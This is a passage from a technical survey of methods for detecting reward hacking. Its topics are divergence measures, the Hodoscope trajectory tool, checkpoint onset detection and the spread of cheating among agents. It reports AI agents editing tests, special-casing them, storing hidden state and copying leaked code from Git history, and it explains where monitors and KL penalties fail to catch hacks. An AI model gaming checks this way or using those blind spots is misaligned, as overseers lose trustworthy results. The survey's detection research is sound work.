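On the COVID task, the mean Jensen–Shannon score ranked 19 of the 42 pairs of policies correctly, slightly worse than guessing, while the range of the Hellinger distance ranked 37 correctly. The problematic policies tended to tighten restrictions before hospitals filled up, so a few decisions may account for most of the difference. On the bottleneck task, where a highway narrows from four lanes to one, the mean did better. Someone without labels would not have known whether to use the mean or the range. On the merge task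 with average speed as the proxy, where the hacking policy parks cars on the ramp, both means were about as accurate as guessing.

The benchmark is also small, with 10 to 23 policies per task, and one researcher assigned all the labels. Pan and colleagues report a second measure, the F-1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) and recall (the share of problematic policies that are flagged). They report it at the threshold that makes it highest. On the first merge task, all three detectors reach 0.824, but a detector that flagged every policy would score the same, because seven of the ten policies are problematic.

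Pan and colleagues used small or medium-sized networks as trusted policies because these had earned reasonable true reward without hacking. On the speed task, the trusted network had a single layer of four units. Larger networks tend to hack more in these environments, but they also act differently for other reasons, and a distance score does not separate those differences from hacking.

### Similar actions, different states

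Comparing actions one situation at a time can miss effects that build up. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of the insulin simulator, where the proxy includes the cost of insulin, so a policy trained on it gives slightly less insulin than the trusted policy in each situation. The two policies' action probabilities stay close, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range because each small shortfall changes the state in which the next dose is chosen.

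They use a simpler environment to prove that this can defeat almost any penalty on action probabilities. It has four states. In two of them the agent is stuck and the true reward and the proxy agree, at 1 in one state and −1 in the other. In the third state the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1. The agent can leave it for the fourth state, where the values are reversed, but can never come back. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and the trusted policy leaves the third state with probability 1% per step and the suspect policy with probability 2%. The two policies differ only in that state, where their squared Hellinger distance is about 0.0009. But of their discounted time in the last two states, the trusted policy spends half in the good one and the suspect policy only a third. As the discount factor approaches 1, with the leaving probabilities scaled to match, the difference in actions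 shrinks towards zero while the difference in time spent hardly changes.

A detector can avoid this problem by comparing where the policies go. The visit counts from the theorem on random policies, scaled to add up to 1, form a policy's occupancy measure:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

A policy's return is its average reward under its occupancy measure, so two policies with similar occupancy measures must have similar returns under any reward that does not take extreme values.

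For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, comparing responses is the same as comparing occupancy, because the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the model has no influence on which prompts arrive. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two KL divergences are also equal if each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Neither argument applies to an agent that runs commands or talks to a user over many turns, because the environment's replies may be random and the agent can reach the same state in several ways.

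### A bound on the change in true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from the occupancy measure. It uses the chi-squared divergence between the suspect policy $\pi$ and the trusted policy $\pi_0$:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}.$$

Dividing by the trusted policy's frequency makes this divergence large when the suspect often does something that the trusted policy seldom does.

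The derivation starts from the standardised rewards in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy, with $\tilde Z$ for the proxy and $Z$ for the true reward. Under the trusted policy, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. Let $W=\tilde Z-rZ$ be the part of the proxy that a linear fit to the true reward leaves unexplained. Under the trusted policy, $W$ has mean 0 and variance $1+r^2-2r^2=1-r^2$.

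Let $\tilde g$ be the suspect's gain in proxy reward over the trusted policy, in standard deviations, and $g$ its gain in true reward. These are the averages of $\tilde Z$ and $Z$ under the suspect, so the average of $W$ there is $\tilde g-rg$. Because $W$ averages zero under the trusted policy,

$$\tilde g-rg=\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_0}\big)W=\sum_{s,a}\Big[\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_0}}\,W\Big]\Big[\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_0}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_0}}}\Big].$$

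The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products like this one to the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together. Here those sums are the variance of $W$ and the chi-squared divergence, so $\tilde g-rg\le\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives the bound:

$$g\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\tilde g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has gone up. With a correlation of 0.8, for which $\sqrt{1-r^2}=0.6$, a proxy gain of 1.6 standard deviations and a divergence of 4, the bound is $(1.6-0.6\times2)/0.8=0.5$, so the suspect is at least half a standard deviation better than the trusted policy. If the divergence is 9 instead, the bound is $(1.6-0.6\times3)/0.8=-0.25$, and the test is inconclusive because the suspect could be slightly worse than the trusted policy or much better.

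The four-state example shows that the pessimism can be justified. With a correlation of 0.8, the suspect's proxy return is 0.033 higher than the trusted policy's, and the divergence between the states they visit is 0.011. The bound allows a loss of up to 0.037 in true reward, and the actual loss is 0.033.

The test can rule out reward hacking, but it cannot confirm it in a policy whose proxy score has risen. The same inequality gives an upper limit on the true gain, $(\tilde g+\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2})/r$, which is positive whenever the proxy gain is positive, so the true reward may also have risen.

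Clearing a policy is also hard if the proxy is weak. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the proxy gain cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With a correlation of 0.8, a policy passes if its proxy gain is more than 60% of that maximum. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain must exceed 95%, so nearly all of the policy's departure from the trusted policy has to be in the direction that most increases the proxy reward. If the policy ever does something the trusted policy never does, the divergence is infinite and the test is inconclusive. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which a policy that does only things the trusted policy sometimes does improves both rewards, yet no policy makes the bound positive. In other environments with the same correlation, the policy that maximises the bound is the best one under the true reward.

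### What the test needs to know

Estimating the correlation $r$ requires some data on the true reward, but only for the trusted policy's behaviour. For example, a city could measure commute times during one month of ordinary driving and not need to measure them again. The bound is sensitive to the estimate, though. In the example with a proxy gain of 1.6 and a divergence of 4, any correlation below 0.6 makes the bound negative.

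The divergence is also an estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to predict which of the two policies produced a given state and action. With enough data, its output $\hat d(s,a)$ approaches the logarithm of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}$, and the average of $e^{\hat d}-1$ over the state-action pairs that the suspect policy visits estimates the divergence. When states and actions are discrete, the follow-up paper *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) counts visits directly instead of training a discriminator.

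Either way, rare behaviour makes the divergence hard to estimate. Suppose the suspect spends 1% of its time in a state where the trusted policy spends 0.01%. That state adds about 1 to the divergence. If the trusted policy's rate is actually 0.001%, the state adds about 10, which would overturn the favourable verdict in the example. At either rate, a sample of 1,000 steps from the trusted policy would probably contain no visits to the state.

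Laidlaw and colleagues tested the divergence as a way to prevent hacking, not to detect it. They trained policies on the proxy minus a penalty for distance from the trusted policy. In the insulin simulator, the trusted policy's true reward, in thousands, was −72.6, and training on the proxy with no penalty lowered it to −599.0. With a penalty on action probabilities it was −73.4 or −74.8, depending on the divergence, which is no improvement on the trusted policy. With a chi-squared penalty on occupancy it was −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. Results were similar in the pandemic simulator, with less improvement. The occupancy measure did well, but each penalized result uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, and a team without the true reward could not have picked that weight. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test how often a large divergence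 correctly identifies a finished policy as a hack.

### Harmless novelty

An agent can move far from the trusted policy by getting better, as the larger Riverraid agents did. If a small agent had been the trusted policy, a distance detector would probably have flagged the larger agents along with the agents that exploited the frozen-plane bug.

How often this happens depends on how good the trusted policy is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that if the trusted policy is poor, a strong penalty limits the new policy to its level, while a weak one allows the exploit. Setting a detector's alarm threshold raises the same difficulty, because every good policy is far from a bad trusted one.

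Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether distance can separate the two kinds of departure. They used four small gridworlds with known exploits. In one, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points each time the agent presses it, and the best way to keep pressing it moves the box down. In each world they compared three policies: a "frozen" policy trained in a version without the exploit, which served as the trusted policy; an "oracle" trained on the true reward; and a policy that hacked. They scored each policy by its observed return minus $\lambda$ times its occupancy divergence from the frozen policy, and checked whether any positive $\lambda$ would rank the oracle first.

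There may be no penalty weight $\lambda$ that ranks the oracle above both the frozen policy and the hacker. Suppose the frozen policy earns a reward of 0, the oracle 2 and the hacker 10, and that the oracle is at distance 1 from the frozen policy and the hacker at distance 3. The oracle beats the frozen policy only if $2-\lambda > 0$, so $\lambda$ must be below 2. It beats the hacker only if $2-\lambda > 10-3\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must be above 4. No weight meets both conditions, even though the hacker is three times as far away as the oracle, because the exploit earns so much more reward.

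Opryshko and colleagues tried two divergences, KL and the square root of chi-squared, and two ways of making the agents' actions random. Across the four worlds, that gives 16 combinations, each with ten training runs. In nine of the 16, no run had a workable weight. One world, in which the agent can flip a switch that makes worthless rocks score 10 points, failed in every combination. Another, in which a supervisor is present only half the time, succeeded in all ten runs with one kind of randomness but in only four or five with the other. A success means only that a suitable weight exists, and finding it required knowing which policy was the oracle.

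Their own method relies on trusted data instead of a trusted policy. The agent first learns to predict rewards from experience that contains no hacking. When an observed reward later disagrees with the prediction, the method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then estimates how each copy would score under the rewards the agent has learned to predict so far. If the copy with the new experience does worse, the method discards that experience. In the box world, learning from the faulty cell would make the agent push the box up less often, which would lower its estimated score, so the method discards the experience from that cell. A policy that pushed the box up faster would pass, even if it were far from the frozen policy.

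The method performed about as well as the oracle in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks. Comparing copies was not always necessary, since an agent that permanently kept its original reward predictions matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. The method depends on those predictions staying accurate in new situations. When Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten, which changed only how the world looked, the method rejected the exploit less consistently.

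### Hacking at low divergence

Conversely, a small divergence does not show that a policy is safe. Teams that train language models on human preferences usually penalise or monitor the KL divergence from the model they started with, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this divergence can stay close to zero while the proxy reward increases without limit.

Suppose a reward model gives ordinary responses scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but has an error that gives one odd response 10,000 points. The trusted model produces that response once in a million times. After training, the new model produces it once in a thousand times and is otherwise unchanged. The average reward has risen by 10, and the KL divergence is

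$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001}+0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999}\approx0.006.$$

If rewards followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.006 could raise the average reward by at most 0.11.

The general result is about heavy-tailed rewards, those whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues take all the outcomes with a reward above some threshold $t$ and raise their total probability to $c/t$. The average reward then goes up by roughly $c$ or more, because a fraction $c/t$ of outcomes is worth at least $t$. The KL divergence is at most about

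$$\frac ct\,\ln\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{reward}>t)},$$

and for a heavy-tailed reward the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$. Raising the threshold therefore sends the divergence to zero while the gain remains, and $c$ can be as large as one likes. They note that the weakness also affects KL divergence between occupancy measures.

A low KL divergence still limits how many responses have changed. In the example, 999 in 1,000 are as good as before, so the damage is small unless the remaining one is dangerous. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the new model might not count as hacking, since its true reward could equal the trusted model's. But a low divergence cannot show that the rise in reward reflects better work, and in this example none of the rise does.

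The chi-squared divergence reacts much more strongly, because it depends on the ratio of the two frequencies, while KL depends on the logarithm of that ratio. In the same example it is about 1. But the bound based on it can also fail here, because a team that estimated the correlation and the standard deviation from 1,000 trusted responses would almost certainly miss the odd one. With estimates of 0.8 and 1, the team would calculate a bound of $(10-0.6)/0.8=11.75$ and wrongly clear the model. It could still detect that its estimates for the proxy are wrong, because a proxy gain of 10 standard deviations is impossible when the divergence is 1.

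Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have such heavy tails. They used each model to score 30,000 random token strings, and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model as well. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best string they found in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of more than 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward, so monitoring the divergence would easily catch it. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and the reward models date from 2024 or earlier.

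Verifiers that pay 0 or 1 cannot produce runaway rewards, but the KL divergence has a different problem with them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) considers the policy that maximises the verifier's reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model. For each prompt $x$ and response $y$ it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every accepted response has the same reward, so every one of them grows by the same factor, whether it is correct or not. On each prompt, the hacked share of accepted responses stays exactly as it was in the reference model.

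The divergence therefore carries no information about hacking in this ideal case. If training raises acceptance on a prompt from 60% to 80% in this way, the KL divergence is about 0.09, whether 10% or 90% of the accepted responses are hacked. The overall hacked share can still rise, because prompts differ. Suppose the reference model passes an easy prompt 90% of the time, always honestly, and a hard one 10% of the time, always by an exploit. Hacked responses then make up 10% of all accepted responses. As the penalty weakens, acceptance on both prompts approaches 100% and the overall hacked share approaches 50%, although the share within each prompt stays the same. Real networks also share parameters between prompts, and *Wrong the Same Way* finds that this sharing can suppress or amplify hacking.

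Averaging also hides exploits, as in the 200-step example. Wang and colleagues note that the KL penalty adds up changes in token probabilities regardless of what the tokens do. A model can become more flattering, for instance, by changing a few words per response. They cite several findings of severe over-optimisation in models trained under strict KL limits.

### Recent tests on language models

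Work from 2025 and 2026 uses divergence more successfully, for narrower tasks. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study training with several rewards at once, where an easy reward can crowd out a hard one. When they added a reward for answers under 200 tokens to a reward for correct mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to give bare nine-token guesses. It solved 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 63% when trained on the correctness reward alone.

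One way to choose which reward to trust is to train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and measure how far each copy moves. The reward that moves the model least becomes the anchor, and the other rewards count only when a response satisfies the anchor. In mathematics, the copies trained on the easy rewards moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, and in programming between 12 and 21 times as far. Correctness moved the model least in every setting, so it was always the anchor. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 58% of the problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than with the correctness reward alone.

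The direction of the KL divergence matters a lot in this test. Li and colleagues use the reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's responses, while the forward KL averages over the original model's. If training produces a shortcut that makes up half of the trained model's responses but only one in a million of the original model's, the reverse KL is about 6.2 and the forward KL about 0.7. If the shortcut makes up only one in a trillion of the original model's responses, the reverse KL rises to 13.1, but the forward KL stays at 0.7 because samples from the original model almost never include the shortcut. In one of the mathematics experiments, the forward KL wrongly ranked the brevity reward (0.15) below correctness (0.68).

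This is good evidence that a large shift can expose an easy exploit, in a setting where the researchers could compare two rewards and needed no absolute threshold. The evidence is weaker for subtle exploits. Li and colleagues assume that at least one reward has no shortcut that is rare in the original model, and they warn that a small shift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. If the original model already uses an exploit often, rewarding that exploit may change the model very little.

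Another approach measures distance between a reward model's internal representations of responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) fits a distribution to the representations of the trusted model's responses, then measures the share of the new model's responses that are outliers, meaning that a response drawn from the fitted distribution would have less than a 1% chance of lying so far from the centre. The paper reports that this share rises as hacking emerges and stays low when its own training method prevents hacking. The measure can detect a change in meaning even if only a few words differ. But it treats unusual responses as signs of hacking, including any that are unusual because they are better.

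*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) has the most extensive data on what a team can learn from KL divergence, although it studies unwanted side effects of updating a model, not reward hacking. It measures how often 256 updated versions of six models changed multiple-choice answers that the update was supposed to leave alone. These changes tracked the KL divergence from the old model on the same questions, but the mean divergence was not enough to predict them. At the same mean, models updated by two methods that learn from preferences or rewards changed about 0.6 times as many answers as models trained on examples.

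The KL divergence on an individual question gives a firmer result, because a small enough value rules out a changed top answer without any labels. If the old model's top answer leads the next one by a margin $g_0$ in probability, an update can reverse their order only if the divergence on that question is at least $g_0^2/2$, which is 0.08 for a lead of 0.4. At or above that threshold, the answer may have improved, worsened or stayed the same. The paper recommends the check only for deciding whether a model is worth auditing.

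## Comparing models, tasks and checkpoints when none is trusted

A team without a trusted policy can still compare its agents with one another. If one model out of fifteen often does something that the others rarely do, that behaviour is worth reviewing, even if nobody knows which models, if any, are free of reward hacking. Comparison avoids the impossibility results by assuming that hacking is more common in some groups of runs than in others, and by having a reviewer who knows the task decide whether the behaviour is hacking.

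### From runs to a map of actions

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that makes such comparisons for agents that write software. The tool takes trajectories sorted into groups, such as one group per model, or one model on two versions of a task. It splits each trajectory into actions, which are single tool calls like reading a file or running a test. A language model then summarises what the agent did in each action and its likely reason, using two short lines and leaving out file and library names. Two agents that read part of a source file in different projects should get nearly the same summary. Without this step, actions would tend to group by project instead of by purpose.

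An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers. t-SNE, a standard plotting method, then places the actions on a flat map, keeping neighbours together where possible. Hodoscope repeats points from the smaller groups while drawing the map so that the largest group doesn't determine the layout, then discards the copies.

For each group $g$, Hodoscope estimates a density $\hat f_g$ by putting a small bell-shaped bump on each of the group's actions and averaging the bumps. With $K$ groups, the density difference at a point $p$ is

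$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p).$$

Each group's density adds up to 1 over the map, so a group does not stand out just because it has more runs. Suppose three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 at some point. Subtracting the average of the other two densities from the first model's gives $0.30-0.03=0.27$, so its map is red there. The same calculation for the second model gives $0.02-0.17=-0.15$, so its map is blue there.

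A reviewer can click on points in the red regions and read the original actions, or go through a ranked list. The list begins with the action in the most distinctive region. After that, Hodoscope repeatedly adds the action with the highest score,

$$\text{score}(i)=w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big)\cdot\min_{j\in S}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert,$$

where $S$ is the set of actions already on the list and $x_i$ is an action's position on the map. The weight $w$ rescales the density difference to lie between 0 and 1, with 0.1 for a difference of zero. Because of the distance term, the list does not keep showing the same behaviour. An action with full weight that lies 0.2 away from one already listed scores 0.2, while an ordinary action with weight 0.1 at a distance of 3 scores 0.3 and comes first.

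### The Commit0 leak

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes the code from software libraries and asks agents to write it again. Zhong and colleagues compared the model MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 others and saw a cluster of commands for reading the project's history in Git, the program that stores earlier versions of the code. The benchmark had left the original code in that history, so an agent could find and copy it. This flaw was previously unknown. The maintainers then removed the history and scored the models again.

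| Model | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

These scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, so each model may have attempted 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight to solving three, and the other four models each solved two fewer. A drop of two could be ordinary variation between runs, but MiniMax-M2.5's drop of five is harder to attribute to chance. Its running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it could no longer copy.

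Zhong and colleagues also recovered two known exploits. On SWE-bench, where agents repair reported bugs, the model iQuest-Coder-V1 had run on outdated software images whose Git history included the future fixes. The command `git log`, which lists that history, made up only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions, but these formed a visible cluster in a comparison with four other models. The second exploit involved ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. Comparing GPT-5's runs on these tasks with its runs on the original, solvable versions produced separate clusters for editing the tests, writing special cases for them, and storing hidden state to get past them.

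Each of the three investigations took less than ten minutes and required reading at most 12 actions. But the researchers did the reviewing themselves, and two of them had helped create ImpossibleBench. Someone who knew less about how coding agents cheat might need longer.

### How much the comparison contributes

To measure the saving, Zhong and colleagues wrote simple rules that identify clear-cut hacks, such as an edit to a test file, and counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first such hack. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, each using a random half of the actions.

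| Version of the method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No density weighting at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Outlier detection (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

A reviewer reading actions in random order needs to read between 6 and 23 times as many as one who follows Hodoscope's list. But on two of the three benchmarks, little of this improvement comes from comparing groups, the method's central idea. Without the comparison, the method favours whatever the group does often, and this found the Git commands on Commit0 and SWE-bench almost as quickly. The comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where edits to test files were 1.1% of the actions. Even there, results without it varied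 greatly between repetitions, with an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 72.

Summaries helped most on SWE-bench. A summariser and an embedding model from 2024 did about as well as newer ones, so the choice of language model mattered little. HDBSCAN, a clustering method, ranked actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters. It did worse than Hodoscope on every benchmark, even though Zhong and colleagues used the correct labels to choose its best setting. It can't distinguish a single odd action from a habit found in only one group.

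### Different is not yet wrong

These counts measure how soon the reviewer sees a hack, and assume that the reviewer will recognise it. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of iQuest's `git log` commands and asked whether it was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step". When they added a description of the exploit, the model flagged the same command.

The first answer was reasonable, because programmers read a project's history all the time. The command is a hack only if the history contains the answer and the agent uses it, and neither can be determined from the command alone. On Commit0, the strongest confirmation came from repairing the benchmark and rescoring the models, which is evidence from outside the comparison.

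Examples from one investigation can help or hurt a model's judgment of the next set of runs. Zhong and colleagues added six hacks found with Hodoscope to a judge's instructions. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC on ImpossibleBench rose from 0.619 to 0.684. The AUROC of GPT-5.4-mini, a much better judge, fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and the share of hacks it caught at 5% false positives fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made GPT-5.4-mini focus on those patterns.

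Many differences between groups are harmless. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared an agent's behaviour before and after reinforcement learning and found that the largest changes were all increases in exploration. A GPT-5 judge preferred the trained agent's run in 25 of 30 pairs matched by task, and the paper classifies the change as legitimate. A tool like Hodoscope would presumably have coloured this exploration red.

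Hodoscope's map is also only a visual guide, so a red region could be noise. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical test. Two models answer the same prompts, which are grouped by topic. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of how they differ. A second language model, not told which model wrote each answer, scores how well new answers fit that description. The difference counts as real if the scores separate the two models after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

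In a trial where one model had secretly been given a persona, the method recovered the persona in every run. The method was then used to compare a Llama model with a version trained on another model's reasoning. On one set of prompts, about 108 of 135 proposed differences passed the test. Those that passed are very likely real, but the test cannot identify any of them as a fault.

### Finding when hacking began

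The checkpoints of a single training run can also serve as groups to compare. A medical answer that ends with praise for its own quality may look harmless in isolation. If almost no answers do this at step 100 but most do at step 500, training has probably rewarded it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent can locate the start of such a change. In rubric-based training, a language model scores each response against written criteria, and any quirk in its taste becomes part of the reward. They planted a known quirk by adding a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

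$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b.$$

Here $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response, such as certain words, a friendly closing, self-praise or a fixed layout, and 0 otherwise. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B in eight such runs, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six. Because they recorded the clean score and the bonus separately, they could date the onset of exploitation to the first step where both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step as the reference and the full range as its uncertainty.

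The detector, RHDA, is a language model with tools for reading samples and running calculations. It receives the prompts, responses, criteria and total scores for each step, but not the clean score or the bonus. It typically samples early and late checkpoints, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how common it is at several steps, and then searches more closely where the frequency rises.

Over the six runs, RHDA's best version missed the reference by a total of 120 steps. Of these, 82 came from one run in which the shortcut spread so gradually that the reference range ran from step 301 to step 443. A general coding agent using the same language model missed by 198 steps in total, and one using Claude Opus by 274. Monitors that judged sampled checkpoints one at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints is not enough either. In an exploratory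 trial with a different language model, the agent looked mainly at those two and put the onset at the last one, step 631, when the reference was step 116.

RHDA sometimes identified when the reward hacking began but misidentified its cause. In one run, the planted quirk was a preference for self-praise and the reference onset was step 460. One version of RHDA put the onset at step 459 but described the problem as a formatting template. It had found when the responses changed, which is easier than finding what the judge was wrongly rewarding.

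All six test runs contained hacking, and Wang and colleagues report no detector results for the two runs where none emerged. The errors therefore show how accurately RHDA dates a hack that is there, but not how often it would flag a healthy run, which also changes during training. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two training runs in the board game Diplomacy, one that kept improving and one that stalled. They had a separate model read the game transcripts and used a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts. These features began to separate the runs at step 6, and the rewards diverged at step 9. The most important difference was that the better run had learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game, which is a legitimate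 skill.

The same successful run contained a hack. Agents earned 0.02 points for every message sent during certain phases, and late in training they sent more and more duplicate messages. They also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Both the skill and the hack appear as features that grow during training, and a person has to know the rules of the game to tell them apart.

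An early checkpoint is also useful only if it is fairly free of reward hacking. Wang and colleagues found that shortcuts appeared sooner if they tended to accompany good answers at the start of training. Those that were slightly more common in good answers than bad ones appeared by about step 120, while self-praise, which went with bad answers, appeared after step 450. A shortcut that initially accompanies good answers is probably also harder for a reviewer to recognise, because it may increase along with answer quality at first.

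### Inferring what training rewarded

A change between two policies can also be summarised as a reward, by taking the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and solving it for the reward:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x),$$

where the last term is the same for every response to a prompt. If training made one response eight times as likely and left another unchanged, it acted as though the first were worth $\beta\ln 8\approx2.1\beta$ more.

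*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this reward from samples alone. For each prompt, the method mixes one response from the trained model with four from the original, and a network is trained to pick out the trained model's response. The network's score for each response serves as the estimate of $R$. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the recovered and actual rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. New policies trained on the recovered reward won 46% to 49% of comparisons against the policies they were meant to imitate, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable.

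This accuracy measures agreement with the proxy reward, so a perfect reconstruction would also reproduce the proxy's mistakes. For example, if a verifier gives a reward of 0 or 1, a correct answer and a wrong answer that the verifier accepts would get the same reward.

Beigi and colleagues therefore need labels to find the hacks. They split the recovered reward into contributions from separate features, again with a sparse autoencoder, and collect about 100 to 500 known hacked responses. They treat a feature as suspect if it raises the reward of these responses and its contribution to them is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. The suspicion score for any other response is the total contribution of the suspect features. This score had an AUROC of 0.91 for a synthetic hack, 0.88 for padded answers and 0.86 for needless refusals, while the proxy reward had 0.68 to 0.72.

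Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting the examples requires some idea of what hacking looks like in that domain, so the method is poorly suited to hacks that nobody expects. Several rewards can also explain the same change in behaviour, and the features depend on which one the network learns. Someone with no labelled hacks could still read the list of features as a description of what training encouraged, much like the differences Pope and colleagues found.

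### When every group hacks

All these methods fail if the groups hack equally often, and the density formula shows how quickly the signal fades. Suppose $m$ of the $K$ groups use an exploit and each has density $h$ at its place on the map, while the other groups never use it. For a group that hacks, the difference is

$$h-\frac{(m-1)h}{K-1}=h\,\frac{K-m}{K-1}.$$

With 15 models, a single hacking model shows the full difference $h$. If five hack, each shows $0.71h$, which may partly explain why the Commit0 leak was easy to see even though at least five models had benefited from it. If 14 hack, each shows only $0.07h$, but the one model that doesn't hack has a difference of $-h$ and would stand out in blue. If all 15 hack, the map is blank at that point.

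Agents that read each other's work can approach that state quickly, as Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Its 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents solved programming problems from ImpossibleBench in which one test was wrong. Their instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among these, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

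Nearly all the agents in such a team end up doing the same thing, so comparing them with one another would reveal little. Comparing the team with copies of the same model working alone would be much more informative. Engineers can often arrange this comparison, but only if they suspect that contact between agents matters.

Catching cheats does not prevent other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

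In larger networks, hacking spread but stayed uneven. Vaid connected 256 agents so that each saw the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Because every agent was a copy of the same model, sorting runs by what each agent had read would have revealed this difference, but sorting them by model would not.

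Groups that share instructions can also come to hack alike without any contact. Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty record, 4 of 68 team agents cheated. If every model in a comparison is given such a sentence, hacking may rise in all of them, and comparing the models will not show that the sentence caused it.

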